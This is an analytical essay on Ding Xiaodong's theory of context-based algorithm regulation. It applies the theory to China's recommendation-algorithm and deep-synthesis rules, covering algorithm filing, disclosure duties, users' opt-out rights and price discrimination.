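# Ding Xiaodong on China's rules for recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

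## Ding Xiaodong's theory of algorithm regulation and the two Chinese rules

Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing, writes on personal data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. In *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, an article in the journal *Frontiers of Law in China*, Ding (2022) argued that the rules for an algorithm should depend on who uses it, on whom, and in what field.

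Around the same time, Chinese regulators wrote two sets of rules for particular kinds of algorithm. The recommendation provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, govern online services that use algorithms to select and rank what people see. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, govern services that use algorithms to make or alter text, images, sound and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads on both. Ding's theory offers a way to test whether rules like these, each written for one technology, can suit the very different settings in which people use it.

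### What the two rules regulate

A recommendation algorithm picks, out of far too many items, the few to put in front of a particular person, and puts them in order. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, a Chinese article on the layers of algorithmic transparency, describes a common technique called collaborative filtering. The platform collects data on what its users do, estimates from that how each user would rate each item, and arranges the ratings in a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. It then measures how alike the rows are. One measure is cosine similarity, which for two rows *a* and *b* is

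cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The formula multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two rows. If one viewer rates three videos (5, 4, 0), another rates them (4, 5, 0) and a third rates them (0, 0, 5), the first two score 40/41, or about 0.98, while the first and third score 0. So the system shows the first viewer whatever else the second one liked. Some systems estimate the ratings with hidden factors, strings of numbers that fit the data well but correspond to nothing in the real world, and An points out that this makes their structure hard to explain.

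The legal definition covers much more than video feeds. Article 2 of the recommendation provisions, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists algorithms that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select, filter searches, or dispatch and make decisions, provided a service uses them to give users information. The inclusion of dispatching is surprising. China Justice Observer's *China Strengthens Regulation of Algorithm Recommendation Services from TikTok and Other Providers* (2022) illustrates the rules with TikTok pushing videos to users and the delivery platform Meituan scheduling its workers.

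Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using generative algorithms to make or alter content. Article 23 of the CAC's deep synthesis provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) gives deep learning and virtual reality as examples of the technology, along with an open-ended list of uses. The list includes face-swapping and voice conversion, the techniques behind deepfakes, as well as question-and-answer dialogue, music generation, image restoration and the building of virtual scenes. The term therefore covers both repairing an old photograph and forging a politician's speech. The article also distinguishes between providers, who offer a service, "technical supporters", who supply the technology behind it, and users, who make or spread content with it.

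Because generative algorithms appear in Article 2 of the recommendation provisions as well, a single service can fall under both rules.

### Dates, agencies and legal rank

| | Recommendation provisions | Deep synthesis provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Draft for comment | 27 August 2021 | January 2022 |
| CAC approval | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 |
| Date of the order | 31 December 2021 (No. 9) | 25 November 2022 (No. 12) |
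| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Issuing agencies | CAC, the ministries for industry and information technology and for public security, and the market regulator (State Administration for Market Regulation) | CAC and the same two ministries, without the market regulator |

Public comment on the first draft closed on 26 September 2021, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), and the four agencies published the final text on 4 January 2022. Three of them had joined after the draft, and the text expanded accordingly. In a summary of the changes accompanying the translation by Toner and colleagues, Graham Webster links the market regulator's arrival to a new Article 15, which bans platforms from using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Other additions cover online news and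 older users.

Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, told Schoenmakers (2021) in *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* that the August draft was China's first comprehensive regulation of algorithms. He did not think it gave the state much new power, since officials could already step in fairly easily, but it added a clear process that companies could not negotiate away.

Both texts are departmental rules, and China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classifies the recommendation provisions as such. In the Chinese legal order, statutes from the national legislature rank above administrative regulations from the State Council (the central government), which rank above rules from individual ministries and agencies. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is a statute, so it outranks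 both sets of provisions. Under Article 2 of each text, any contrary provision in a law or administrative regulation prevails.

The ranking affects penalties. For many breaches of the recommendation provisions, officials must first look for a penalty in a higher law. They can use the provisions' own sanctions only if they find none. Those sanctions range from a warning to a suspension of updates with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large platform. The statutes leave a lot open, and departmental rules supply more of the detail. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, for example, requires transparency in automated decisions and lets people demand an explanation when a decision has a major effect on them, but An finds it too general to answer the important questions. Leaving detail to departmental rules should in principle suit a theory like Ding's, because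 an agency can write a rule for one setting without reopening a statute.

### Ding's argument

Ding begins by claiming that algorithms are not value-neutral. Ding argues that the law should regulate them because they are decision-making mechanisms in which people and machines interact.

Credit scoring illustrates the claim. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, Wang Menglu (2024) breaks the design of a scoring model into steps. A designer decides what the model should predict (here, creditworthiness), gathers data on past customers, and selects and weights the features that seem relevant. The choices people make at every step favour some borrowers over others. Wang gives the example of Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, which built its systems on data about people who are comfortable using the internet. Such a system may undervalue customers who do little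 online, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Ding then examines three established legal tools. Algorithm disclosure makes an algorithm's logic, purpose or code known. Data empowerment gives individuals rights over their personal data. Anti-discrimination rules forbid unequal treatment. In Ding's view, all three have problems when lawmakers apply them mechanically: disclosure may be technically impossible or give people no useful information, individuals struggle to exercise their data rights, and anti-discrimination law cannot make an algorithm neutral between social groups.

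Ding objects to applying the three tools "mechanically", meaning uniformly, and ends by bringing all of them back as specific rules on disclosure, data rights and discrimination. Ding argues that lawmakers have treated "the algorithm" as one kind of thing, when its legal character changes with its subject (who uses it), its object (the people it acts on) and its field. The article calls these contexts scenarios, and Ding traces the failures of all three tools to their neglect. The proposed remedy is scenario-based regulation, which proceeds case by case and aims at accountable algorithms, meaning roughly that someone must be able to answer for what the algorithm does.

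### One ranking method in two settings

Ding's abstract contains no worked example, but a simple method called *K*-nearest neighbours can provide one. The method, which An lists among the techniques used in recommendation systems, finds the *K* past cases most similar to a new case and assigns the new case to the class that most of them belong to. If *K* is ten, a video platform might find the ten viewers whose histories most resemble yours and show you a cooking video because seven of them watched it to the end. A lender could use the same calculation to find the ten past borrowers who most resemble you and turn you down because seven of them defaulted.

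A video recommender and a lending model differ in almost every way that might matter to the law. A viewer can swipe past a poor suggestion, but a borrower who is refused goes without the loan. An observes that if the bank explains neither how it rates applicants nor why it refused, the borrower cannot adjust and try again. Wang adds that such a model scores applicants by what they share with others in a risk category, regardless of their own merits. It therefore seems reasonable to require lenders to give reasons for each refusal. Engineers can produce these reasons by changing one feature of an application at a time and checking whether the decision changes. If video platforms had to explain each suggestion in the same way, nobody would read the explanations.

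The other two variables, the object and the subject, can change independently. If the viewer of a video feed is a child, the object is different, and a suggestion that an adult would ignore may call for a ban. If a court uses the same method of finding similar past cases, the subject is the state, and a litigant has a claim to reasons that a video app's customer does not have. Wang reports that Chinese courts have run pilot projects in which software reviews evidence, suggests how to try a case and checks whether judgments are consistent.

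China already regulates partly along these lines. The People's Bank of China issued security specifications for financial algorithms in 2020 and, some months later, criteria for evaluating their security, explainability and accuracy. These standards are specific to finance, though Wang notes that they are not binding. The "major effect" threshold in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law also distinguishes the loan from the cooking video, but the same threshold applies in every field.

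One weakness of the theory is that scenarios overlap. An describes shopping platforms that study a customer's spending habits, push goods the customer does not need, and offer credit far beyond what the customer can repay. These platforms recommend products and make lending decisions using the same data, so a regulator with one rule for feeds and another for loans would have to decide which applies. Ding's abstract offers no test for where one scenario stops and the next begins. Without one, a company could describe its service in whatever way brings it under the lighter rule.

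A deeper objection is that some duties perhaps should not vary at all. An argues that transparency does more than help catch faults, because people need to understand the systems that assess them to keep their freedom and dignity. Someone who accepts that will want a minimum requirement that applies in every field. An also rejects a single rule for all algorithms and would vary how binding each duty is, but would base this on the value the duty serves and the technology it depends on, whereas Ding looks first at the setting.

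### The theory as a standard for the rules

The idea of regulating by context predates both sets of provisions. *The Dual Attributes of Personal Information and Behaviorism Regulation* (Ding, 2020) applied it to personal data in January 2020, nineteen months before the first draft on recommendation algorithms. The article rejected both the sweeping view that control over personal information is a basic right and the equally sweeping view that the information is material for other people's free speech. Ding thought each was only partly right, because personal information belongs to an individual and also has to circulate. The article proposed setting the limits of collection and use in each specific context, and the 2022 article takes the same approach to algorithms.

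Ding (2025) continues this line of argument in *From the Internet, Personal Information to Artificial Intelligence*, holding that traditional tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, developed around small-scale, intentional harm and is poorly suited to tiny harms that affect very large numbers of people. Ding proposes shifting the law's focus from individual redress to the protection of groups.

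Ding does not oppose individual rights. In *On the Highlights, Characteristics and Application of Personal Information Protection Law* (Wang and Ding, 2021), he and the Renmin civil lawyer Wang Liming counted the statute's full set of individual rights among its achievements. That praise is consistent with his later criticism of data empowerment only if he was objecting to its mechanical use, which is how he put it.

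*On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* appeared on 23 November 2022, almost nine months after the recommendation provisions took effect and two days before the date on the deep synthesis order. Its abstract mentions neither rule. The theory is therefore a standard for judging the two rules, not Ding's comment on them, and any verdict on a particular article of either text applies Ding's general argument. *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage*, a commentary on the recommendation provisions by a Renmin University legal scholar, could be mistaken for Ding's work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has published it in English, and its heading names Wang Ying as the author.

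On first reading, the recommendation provisions seem to reflect Ding's three variables only in part. Article 2 sorts algorithms by technique, which Ding warns against, and puts a news feed and a courier's schedule under one definition. Later articles restore some of the differences. Minors, older people, workers and consumers each have their own article, which in effect varies the rule by object, and news services need a permit, which varies it by field. Article 23 requires the agencies to grade providers by criteria that include the type of content, the number of users and how far the algorithm interferes with what users do. But the provisions hardly vary by subject, since a start-up, a dominant platform and a public body that run the same kind of service are all "algorithmic recommendation service providers".

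## Algorithm filing, disclosure and the responsibility of platforms

The recommendation provisions require algorithm filing only from providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". These providers must register their algorithms with the CAC and submit a self-assessment.

The provisions do not define that phrase. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a law firm's guide to filing, borrow the definition from a CAC regulation on security assessments. It covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming, mini-programs, and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilize people for a particular activity. They advise companies to read the test broadly, since any service that supplies information to the public may meet it.

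By Ding's standard, the test is a strange way to choose which services must file, because it is based on a service's power over public debate, regardless of how badly the algorithm can hurt one person. A lending model that only scores applicants may not have to file, even though a refusal can do an applicant great harm, while a recipe app with a comment section probably does.

### The filing procedure

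A provider that meets the test has ten working days from the launch of its service to file through an online system. Under Article 24, as translated by Toner and colleagues, it submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content it intends to make public. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it must accept and publish the filing and issue a number. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and explain why. The provider then shows the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. It has ten working days to report any change in what it filed, and 20 to cancel the filing after closing the service.

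Formally, filing is not a licence, because the service may already be running when the regulator first learns of the algorithm, and Article 25 allows refusal only if the papers are incomplete. A separate process covers the algorithm's safety. Article 27 requires the same group of services to carry out a security assessment, and under Article 28 the agencies make their own assessments and set deadlines for fixing the problems they find.

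A provider that does not file faces the sanctions described earlier, starting with a warning. Under Article 33, if a provider obtains a filing by hiding facts or submitting false material, the regulator cancels the filing and issues a warning or public criticism. In grave cases, it imposes the same suspension of updates and fine as for not filing, though only the suspension could seriously hurt a large platform.

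How much the regulator learns depends on what the filing form requires. An registered with the filing system, which he or she last visited in December 2022, and found that companies had to give details about themselves and basic facts about the algorithm. The fields on the model, the training data and the sources of that data were marked optional, and leaving them blank did not affect the filing.

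### What the platform must do itself

Most of a platform's work comes after filing, and most of it applies to all providers, including those that don't have to file. Article 7 gives providers "primary responsibility" (主体责任) for the security of their algorithms, so they must build the controls and answer for them. They need systems for reviewing how their algorithms work, for ethics review, for checking what users post, for protecting data, for countering fraud, and for monitoring security and handling incidents. They must also publish their rules and employ enough specialists for the scale of their service. The August 2021 draft did not require ethics review, according to *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a March 2022 essay by the Cyberspace Administration of China on the legal principles behind the provisions.

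Article 8 requires platforms to review their models, data and results regularly, and bars them from running models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

Platforms also have duties concerning content. They must keep a database of features for recognising illegal and harmful material. When they find illegal material, they must stop its spread, delete it, keep records and report it. They must label any unlabelled synthetic content before it can circulate further. They may not use algorithms to create fake likes, or to manipulate trending lists in order to sway public opinion. Article 11 also requires them to fill front pages, trending searches and pop-ups with material that reflects "mainstream value orientations". The state therefore forbids some manipulation of rankings while requiring another kind. Disclosure about the algorithm alone would not show users how much of a trending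 list came from editors.

Article 16 contains the main duty towards the public. It requires providers to tell users clearly that they use recommendation algorithms, and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms "in a suitable manner". Article 12 goes further, but only encourages providers to make their rules for search, ranking and display transparent and explainable. An notes that the draft had made transparency mandatory, and takes the change as a sign that the drafters were unsure how strict to be.

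Ding seems to have published no comment on filing or on primary responsibility. His general theory supports Article 7 only in part. Ding wants algorithms to be accountable, and the article at least establishes who is responsible. But it prescribes much the same set of systems for a video app and a courier-dispatch service, adjusting only the staffing to the scale of the business. A dispatch service most needs to review whether its delivery times are safe, which the list does not mention.

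### Ding's objections to disclosure, applied to filing

Ding's abstract lists four difficulties with disclosure, without arguing for any of them: it may be technically infeasible, be meaningless, let users game the algorithm, or infringe intellectual property. Shen Weiwei, who teaches law at China University of Political Science and Law, had raised similar difficulties, with examples, in *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019), a critique of the transparency principle. Shen takes transparency to mean disclosing elements such as source code, input data and outputs before anything has gone wrong.

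Disclosing how an algorithm works can help people game it. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, its early method of ranking web pages. Content farms and phishing sites adapted their pages to the criteria and rose in the search results, so Google stopped publishing the criteria and secretly changed the ones it had already disclosed. Filing mostly avoids this problem because the details go to officials, and the public gets only a summary.

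Filing also does much to protect intellectual property. Shen observes that companies usually resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets, as the developer of COMPAS did in the American case of Eric Loomis, a defendant the program had rated as likely to reoffend. Article 29 of the recommendation provisions requires officials who take part in assessment, supervision and inspection to keep commercial secrets confidential, and because the filing's model fields are optional, companies need not hand over the most valuable details. But the penalty articles are aimed at providers, so a company whose secrets leaked from a government office would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

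Technical infeasibility is a harder problem. Many recommenders learn continuously, and Shen points out that an advertising algorithm recalculates after each click, so any disclosed version is out of date almost at once. Even simple methods can be hard to explain fully. An gives the example of *K*-means clustering, which sorts cases into *K* groups by picking *K* centres at random, assigning each case to the nearest one, recalculating the centres and repeating until they settle. The procedure is clear, but a company cannot give a detailed reason for its choice of *K*. Filing avoids these difficulties because it requires very little information, such as the algorithm's type, and "personalised recommendation" remains an accurate description of that type however often the model retrains.

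An thinks the objection has weakened. Engineers can now take a small but influential part of a complex model, fit a simple model such as a linear regression to it, and chart how particular features affect the whole. This costs money and yields an approximation. Still, An's distinction between explaining a model's overall logic and explaining one person's result is useful, because a regulator needs the first and a user usually wants the second.

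The remaining problem, meaningless disclosure, also affects filing. A vague description protects secrets and never goes out of date because it contains so little. Liu Tianlong's (2025) study of the filing duty, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that the limits of what companies must submit are unclear and that there is no mechanism for making the information public. Officials can employ engineers, which most users cannot, but an engineer has little to work on if the company left the model fields blank.

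Shen points to problems that fuller forms would not solve. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, went unnoticed for two years even though anyone could read the software's code. A person in Loomis's position may also still doubt that the published rule was the one applied to the case. A self-assessment raises the same doubt because the company writes it. Article 28 is the better safeguard because it requires platforms to keep network logs and give inspectors technical and data support. Inspectors can use the logs to compare what a platform filed with what its system did.

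### Flexible governance, accountability and the value of knowing

The CAC's essay defends filing as "flexible governance" that collects information, makes information public and encourages companies to govern themselves. The last function is the most plausible, since a company cannot write a self-assessment without somebody looking at the algorithm. The essay offers no evidence for any of the three, which is unsurprising because it appeared two days after the provisions took effect, and it concedes that the filing system needs refining. In language close to Ding's, it praises grading and classification for avoiding "one-size-fits-all" legislation, and counts the filing duty as an example. But it justifies requiring only some services to file by the risk to national security, which is only one of many differences between Ding's scenarios.

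Shen would rather judge actions and their consequences afterwards, when they are usually clearer. Prevention makes sense when it costs less than the harm, but with machine learning it is expensive and may not work. Shen's model is the American litigation over peer-to-peer file sharing. Courts at first looked at whether a network ran through a central server, but by the Grokster case in 2005 they had set the architecture aside and asked whether the company had contributed to infringement. Shen concludes that transparency should play a supporting part, like Dr Watson to Sherlock Holmes. The article predates the recommendation provisions and so does not assess filing, though on its argument Article 28's logs would be preferable to Article 24's forms.

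Ding and Shen agree that a general duty to disclose is a mistake. Ding's abstract still allows for specific disclosure rules where the setting calls for them, while Shen treats disclosure mainly as a way to help establish who is liable.

An disagrees with both, arguing that people benefit from transparency even when it reveals no fault. Someone who knows how a system judges them can adapt to it, decide whether to trust it and avoid being steered by it, and a company that expects to be watched behaves better. An's evidence for the last point is Meituan. Journalists accused its delivery-time algorithm of putting pressure on couriers and endangering traffic, and An thinks it would have been hard to establish legal liability. Meituan nonetheless disclosed and improved the algorithm to protect its image. The case shows that exposure can work where liability is doubtful, but because the pressure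 came from journalists, it is weaker evidence that a legal duty to disclose would have had the same effect.

Shen and An draw different lessons from the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Shen argues that they show an algorithm that depends on wind, speed and angle of flight can fail however transparent it is. An replies, in effect, that the pilots' manual had never mentioned the automatic anti-stall system, so pilots could not work with a system they did not know existed. Both can be right, because publishing the code might not have prevented the crashes, but a page about the system in the manual might have helped a great deal.

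An therefore argues that the notice duty in Article 16 should be strict, since telling people that an algorithm is in use raises no technical difficulty, and finds the existing fine too small. Under An's proposal, a person affected by a public authority's decision could have it annulled if the authority gave no notice. A company that failed to warn of an algorithm's risks would face product liability, with punitive damages if it knew of them. Publishing source code would be voluntary, but anyone who refused would have to explain why. An places filing between these two, with firm deadlines and procedures but flexible content, and so considers the optional fields sensible. An puts the individual right to an explanation in the same middle group, citing Ding for the view that it should be a procedural rule. Ding might well accept the same treatment for filing, but this is an inference.

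### The Beijing order and the industry standard

Chinese regulators have since put more emphasis on public notice. In August 2025, the internet regulator in Beijing ordered major platforms under its supervision to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). It collected the statements in a section of its official WeChat account. The first came from the video apps Douyin and Kuaishou, the search company Baidu, the social network Sina Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing service Didi.

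The order closely follows Article 16, which had already been in force for almost three and a half years. The need to issue it suggests that earlier notices were missing, thin or hard to find. Putting the statements in one place helps journalists and researchers compare them. It helps Didi drivers less, because they need to know how the app sets fares and assigns trips but may get an explanation as general as the one Baidu gives for search.

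In November 2025, the Internet Society of China issued *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), a more detailed, voluntary standard for managing recommendation algorithms that took effect on 24 December. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, drafted it with companies including Kuaishou, Alibaba, Meituan and Didi, so some of the firms under the Beijing order helped write the standard.

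It comes closer to Ding on disclosure than the recommendation provisions do, because what a platform should publish depends on what the algorithm is for. A platform that targets promotions at individual users should state how many coupons it is giving out or the odds of winning a draw, and should tell a user the real reason a coupon did not work, unless that would reveal a trade secret. A platform that ranks products should disclose the main factors in the ranking and clearly label paid placements. These details are useful to shoppers, which answers the objection that disclosure is meaningless, but they revive the problem of gaming, because a seller who learns that a ranking rests on sales and favourable reviews knows to fake them.

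Under the standard, platforms that make a major change to an algorithm should update the public notice within two working days of completing the regulator's "filing and approval" (备案审批). Article 25 provides only for a check that the papers are complete, but the word "approval" suggests that the companies that helped draft the standard expect something closer to permission. Liu reports that lawyers disagree about the legal nature of filing, and argues for treating it as an administrative fact rather than a decision.

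The standard also describes what primary responsibility could mean inside a company. A senior executive should chair an algorithm compliance committee. Testers should check that the running algorithm matches its design documents, which partly addresses Shen's worry about whether the stated rule is the one in use. After an accident, the company should record the cause, the effects and who was responsible, because accountability after the event depends on such evidence. The company keeps these records. When regulators inspect, it should give them its filing materials and explain its algorithms. If an inspection uncovers a major problem, the standard only recommends publishing the results.

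## Users' power to switch off personalisation and contest unfair treatment

Article 17 of the recommendation provisions gives a direct remedy to users who want a different feed. In the translation by Toner and colleagues, a provider must either offer results that ignore the user's individual characteristics or provide a convenient way to switch recommendation off, and must stop the service at once if the user does so. Providers must also let users select or delete their user labels, the tags that record a platform's guesses about their interests and traits. When an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation and bear liability under the law.

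The platform chooses whether to let users switch off recommendation entirely or to offer them results that ignore personal traits. Article 2 counts ranking and search filtering as recommendation, so switching it all off would, on a literal reading, leave a video app with no way to order its videos. Most platforms will presumably prefer the second option, which still lets them rank results by popularity or date.

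### Article 17 and the Personal Information Protection Law

The idea predates 2022. Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law required businesses that tailored search results to a customer's interests to show untailored results as well. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law then applied a similar duty to recommended information and marketing in general.

| | Article 17, recommendation provisions | Article 24, Personal Information Protection Law |
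|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of algorithmic recommendation services | Anyone who uses personal information to make automated decisions |
| Turning personalisation off | Results that ignore personal traits, or an easy way to switch recommendation off | Results that ignore personal traits, or an easy way to refuse |
| User labels | Users can select or delete them | No specific rule |
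| Explanation | The provider must explain when its algorithm has a major effect on users | People can demand an explanation of a decision with a major effect |
| Fully automated decisions | No specific rule | People can refuse a decision with a major effect if software alone makes it |
| Prices | Left to Article 21 | No unreasonable differences in price or other terms |

A platform that gives users no way to switch off personalisation will usually breach both articles, and officials would look first to the statute for a penalty. The statute also covers the state. *China* (2026), a country study of automated decisions by public agencies, notes that the rights to an explanation and to refuse apply to those agencies, but finds implementation the biggest difficulty.

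### One user, before and after

The day after the provisions took effect, the news site Guancha published *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a test of the new switches by Xiong Jie (2022), an IT professional. Xiong described what happened on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

Before a user switches off personalisation, an app like Zhihu predicts which answers that person will want to read. Xiong writes that an internet company generally holds thousands of pieces of information about an ordinary user, including age, occupation, past purchases and home size. Some of it comes from the company's own service, but more comes from mobile carriers, phone makers and firms such as Tencent and Alibaba, which share it through packages of code built into other apps. Engineers then derive new labels from this information. For example, they might use a phone model and a shopping list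 to give a user the label "considerable buying power".

After Xiong switched personalisation off, the tailored answers disappeared and, by a rough count, the "Select" page offered no more than three new items a day. Answers from many days earlier kept reappearing, the first page sometimes showed the same item twice, and nothing from the site's list of popular questions ever appeared. Xiong suspected the company of making the feed dull so that people would turn personalisation back on. One person's count on one app is not enough to establish a motive, and Zhihu may just have lacked a good substitute in the first days. But Article 17 sets no minimum quality for the non-personalised feed, so a platform can comply while making it unattractive to switch personalisation off.

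Article 17 lets users switch off personalised recommendations but contains no rule on collecting data. The app may therefore keep recording what the user reads, likes and searches for, as long as it has a legal basis under the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 28 also requires it to keep network logs. The switch applies to one app at a time, so other companies keep their data on the user. If the user later turns personalisation back on, Article 17 does not prevent the app from using what it gathered in the meantime.

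Deleting a label may also achieve less than the user expects. If the app still has the phone model and the shopping list, it can infer "considerable buying power" again. Wang Ying, the Renmin scholar who wrote *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage*, points out that user labels differ from personal information, and that it will only become clear in practice whether the statutory right to deletion can technically work for them. Some systems may have no readable label to delete. Xiong notes that deep learning, like the hidden factors described earlier, often uses values with no real-world meaning.

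### What Ding wrote about profiling and refusal

*用户画像、个性化推荐与个人信息保护*, Ding's 2019 article in *Global Law Review* on user profiling and personalised recommendation, supports a right to know about profiling and a right to refuse it. The article predates both sets of provisions, so it does not comment on Article 17, but it sets out how Ding thinks opt-outs should work.

The article discusses Zhu Ye's lawsuit against Baidu. Zhu had searched for terms such as "weight loss" and "breast enlargement", and then saw advertisements on other websites for these and for abortions. A court in Nanjing found that Baidu had breached Zhu's privacy, but the appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Baidu's data did not identify Zhu and that Baidu had not made it public. Ding accepts that behavioural data can single out a person without naming them, and so would count it as personal information, but in a separate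 category with lighter duties.

Those duties depend on what the company is doing with the data. For collection, Ding would allow ordinary cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, because people know about them and can delete them. Ding would require users to opt in explicitly to techniques that are much harder to refuse. An "EverCookie" hides copies of itself around the computer and restores any that the user deletes. Fingerprinting recognises a computer by its mix of browser, fonts and plug-ins, and leaves no file to delete. A company could then combine lawfully collected data into profiles, provided it kept them secure, and use people's tastes and habits to recommend things. It could not use sensitive information for recommendations even with consent, so Ding would ban advertisements like the ones Zhu saw.

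### Can a switch answer Ding's objections to data empowerment?

Ding argues in the 2022 abstract that individuals struggle to exercise their data rights and that excessive rights prevent big data and algorithms from working effectively.

Ding's earlier articles help to explain both objections. *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* (2018) argues that private law often fails to protect people's privacy in practice, and proposes treating them as consumers while public law controls the risks. The 2019 article adds that people cannot always judge their own privacy interests well. On the second objection, it argues that recommendation helps small firms in particular, because without it a few large companies might take most of a platform's traffic.

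It also borrows an argument from the American privacy scholars Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove about rights that defeat their own purpose. Suppose a website identifies a visitor only as browser 1234abcd. Before letting the visitor inspect and correct the file it keeps under that label, the website has to check that the file belongs to the person asking, so it must link the file to someone it had no need to identify. The argument is weaker for an app like Zhihu when the user has logged in, because the labels it shows are already tied to that user's account.

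A single switch meets the first objection better than most data rights do, because users can turn off personalisation without a lawyer, a reason or any understanding of the model. But they have to find the switch, and even Xiong, who knew what to look for, spent a fair amount of time locating it in several major apps. The essay suggests that regulators should require express permission before any personalisation begins, on the model of Europe's cookie rules.

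Platforms do not appear to publish how many people switch off personalisation. The closest evidence is a large questionnaire survey by Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022), *算法悖论与制度因应*. It found that Chinese users worry a lot about the risks of algorithms but often act against those worries, partly because recommendation is convenient. A low switch-off rate would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that people are content, cannot find the switch, or dislike profiling but dislike an empty feed more.

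An opt-out default largely answers Ding's second objection, because most people never change a default. If only five users in a hundred change the setting, the platform can still personalise for 95 under Article 17, but for only five under Xiong's opt-in proposal. Small sellers who rely on recommendation to find customers would lose most of their audience under Xiong's proposal.

Ding's treatment of cookies suggests a position between the two. Ding would allow tracking by default where users can easily refuse it, and require prior consent where they can't. Applied to Article 17, this would make an opt-out enough for an app with a plain switch, but a company that buries the switch should have to ask first. Ding does not seem to have drawn this conclusion about the provisions.

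Other scholars have more faith in individual rights. Wang Ying welcomes Article 17 as a grant of "algorithm rights" that extends the approach of data protection law to algorithms. *商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现* (2024) defends rights to know, to an explanation and to refuse as protections for people's independence, and argues that they can work in practice. *迈向数字时代的消费者法* (2024) is closer to Ding in expecting consumer rights based on disclosure to fail. But it concludes that consumers need stronger rights, including the power to intervene in how data and algorithms affect them, whereas Ding's 2019 article puts more of the burden on companies. The disagreement is partly about whether people would use better tools if they had them, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that they would.

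### Price discrimination and the missing ban on biased labels

A switch helps users even less if they do not know that a platform is treating them badly. Chinese consumers have long complained about 大数据杀熟, or "big data swindling", in which a platform uses what it knows about its regular customers to charge them more. Wang Ying cites a 2020 survey in which 73% of respondents opposed it. Article 21 forbids providers from using consumers' preferences, trading habits and similar traits to give them unreasonably different prices or other terms.

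Suppose a travel site offers the same room on the same night for 400 yuan to a new visitor and 460 yuan to a customer who never compares prices. If the site charges more only because it knows this habit, Article 21 seems to forbid it. But the site could reach the same two prices by giving the new visitor a 60-yuan welcome coupon, which many people would consider ordinary marketing. The article does not define "unreasonable", so regulators and courts have to decide which price differences it forbids.

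Article 21 added little to existing law. The culture and tourism ministry had banned the practice for online travel businesses in 2020. In *聚光灯下的新篇章*, a note for the law firm Han Kun, Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2021) report that legislators strengthened the Personal Information Protection Law against it in the final draft. Article 21 also sets no fine of its own, as Article 32 refers officials to other laws and rules.

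Proving a breach is harder, because each customer sees only one price. In October 2026, an article in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, *以法治划定算法应用边界 以伦理确立算法向善坐标*, still warned that detailed profiles make price differences harder to notice. A customer could compare prices before and after switching personalisation off, but prices also change with demand. *算法歧视消费者* (Li Dan, 2021) therefore combines a right to opt out with algorithm advisers inside companies, reviews by industry associations and strict enforcement.

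The draft recommendation provisions went beyond prices and banned "discriminatory or biased user tags". The final Article 10 bans only labels that contain unlawful or harmful information. Wang Ying defends the change, finding the original wording too broad and vague and the new wording easier to apply. But the narrower ban misses labels such as "rural, low income", which contains nothing unlawful or harmful, yet which a platform could use to hide well-paid jobs from the people it describes. Article 21 protects consumers and would not obviously help a job seeker. Article 4 requires fairness in general terms, but neither of the main penalty articles mentions it.

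### Ding's objections to anti-discrimination rules

Ding's abstract gives three reasons to doubt that a sweeping ban would have worked, without illustrating them.

The term "non-machine algorithmic discrimination" seems to mean that the prejudice often comes from people. Xiong recalls that Google's advertising system was more likely to show advertisements for criminal-record checks when someone searched for a name that sounded black. If people had clicked on such advertisements more often after searching for those names, the system would have been copying their behaviour, and a rule aimed at the code would not address the cause.

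Ding also doubts that an algorithm can be neutral about status. If an engineer deletes the sex column from a dataset, the remaining shopping history will often still reveal a person's sex. Neutrality is also sometimes undesirable. To protect minors from harmful videos, as Article 18 requires, a platform has to treat them differently from adults.

Finally, Ding thinks social equality is hard to achieve through such rules. If a lender applies one income threshold to 100 applicants from a rich city and 100 from a poor county, 60 from the city and 30 from the county might pass. The county would then receive half as many loans even though the lender treated everyone alike. A lower threshold for the county would even out the loans by treating applicants differently, but the income gap would remain either way.

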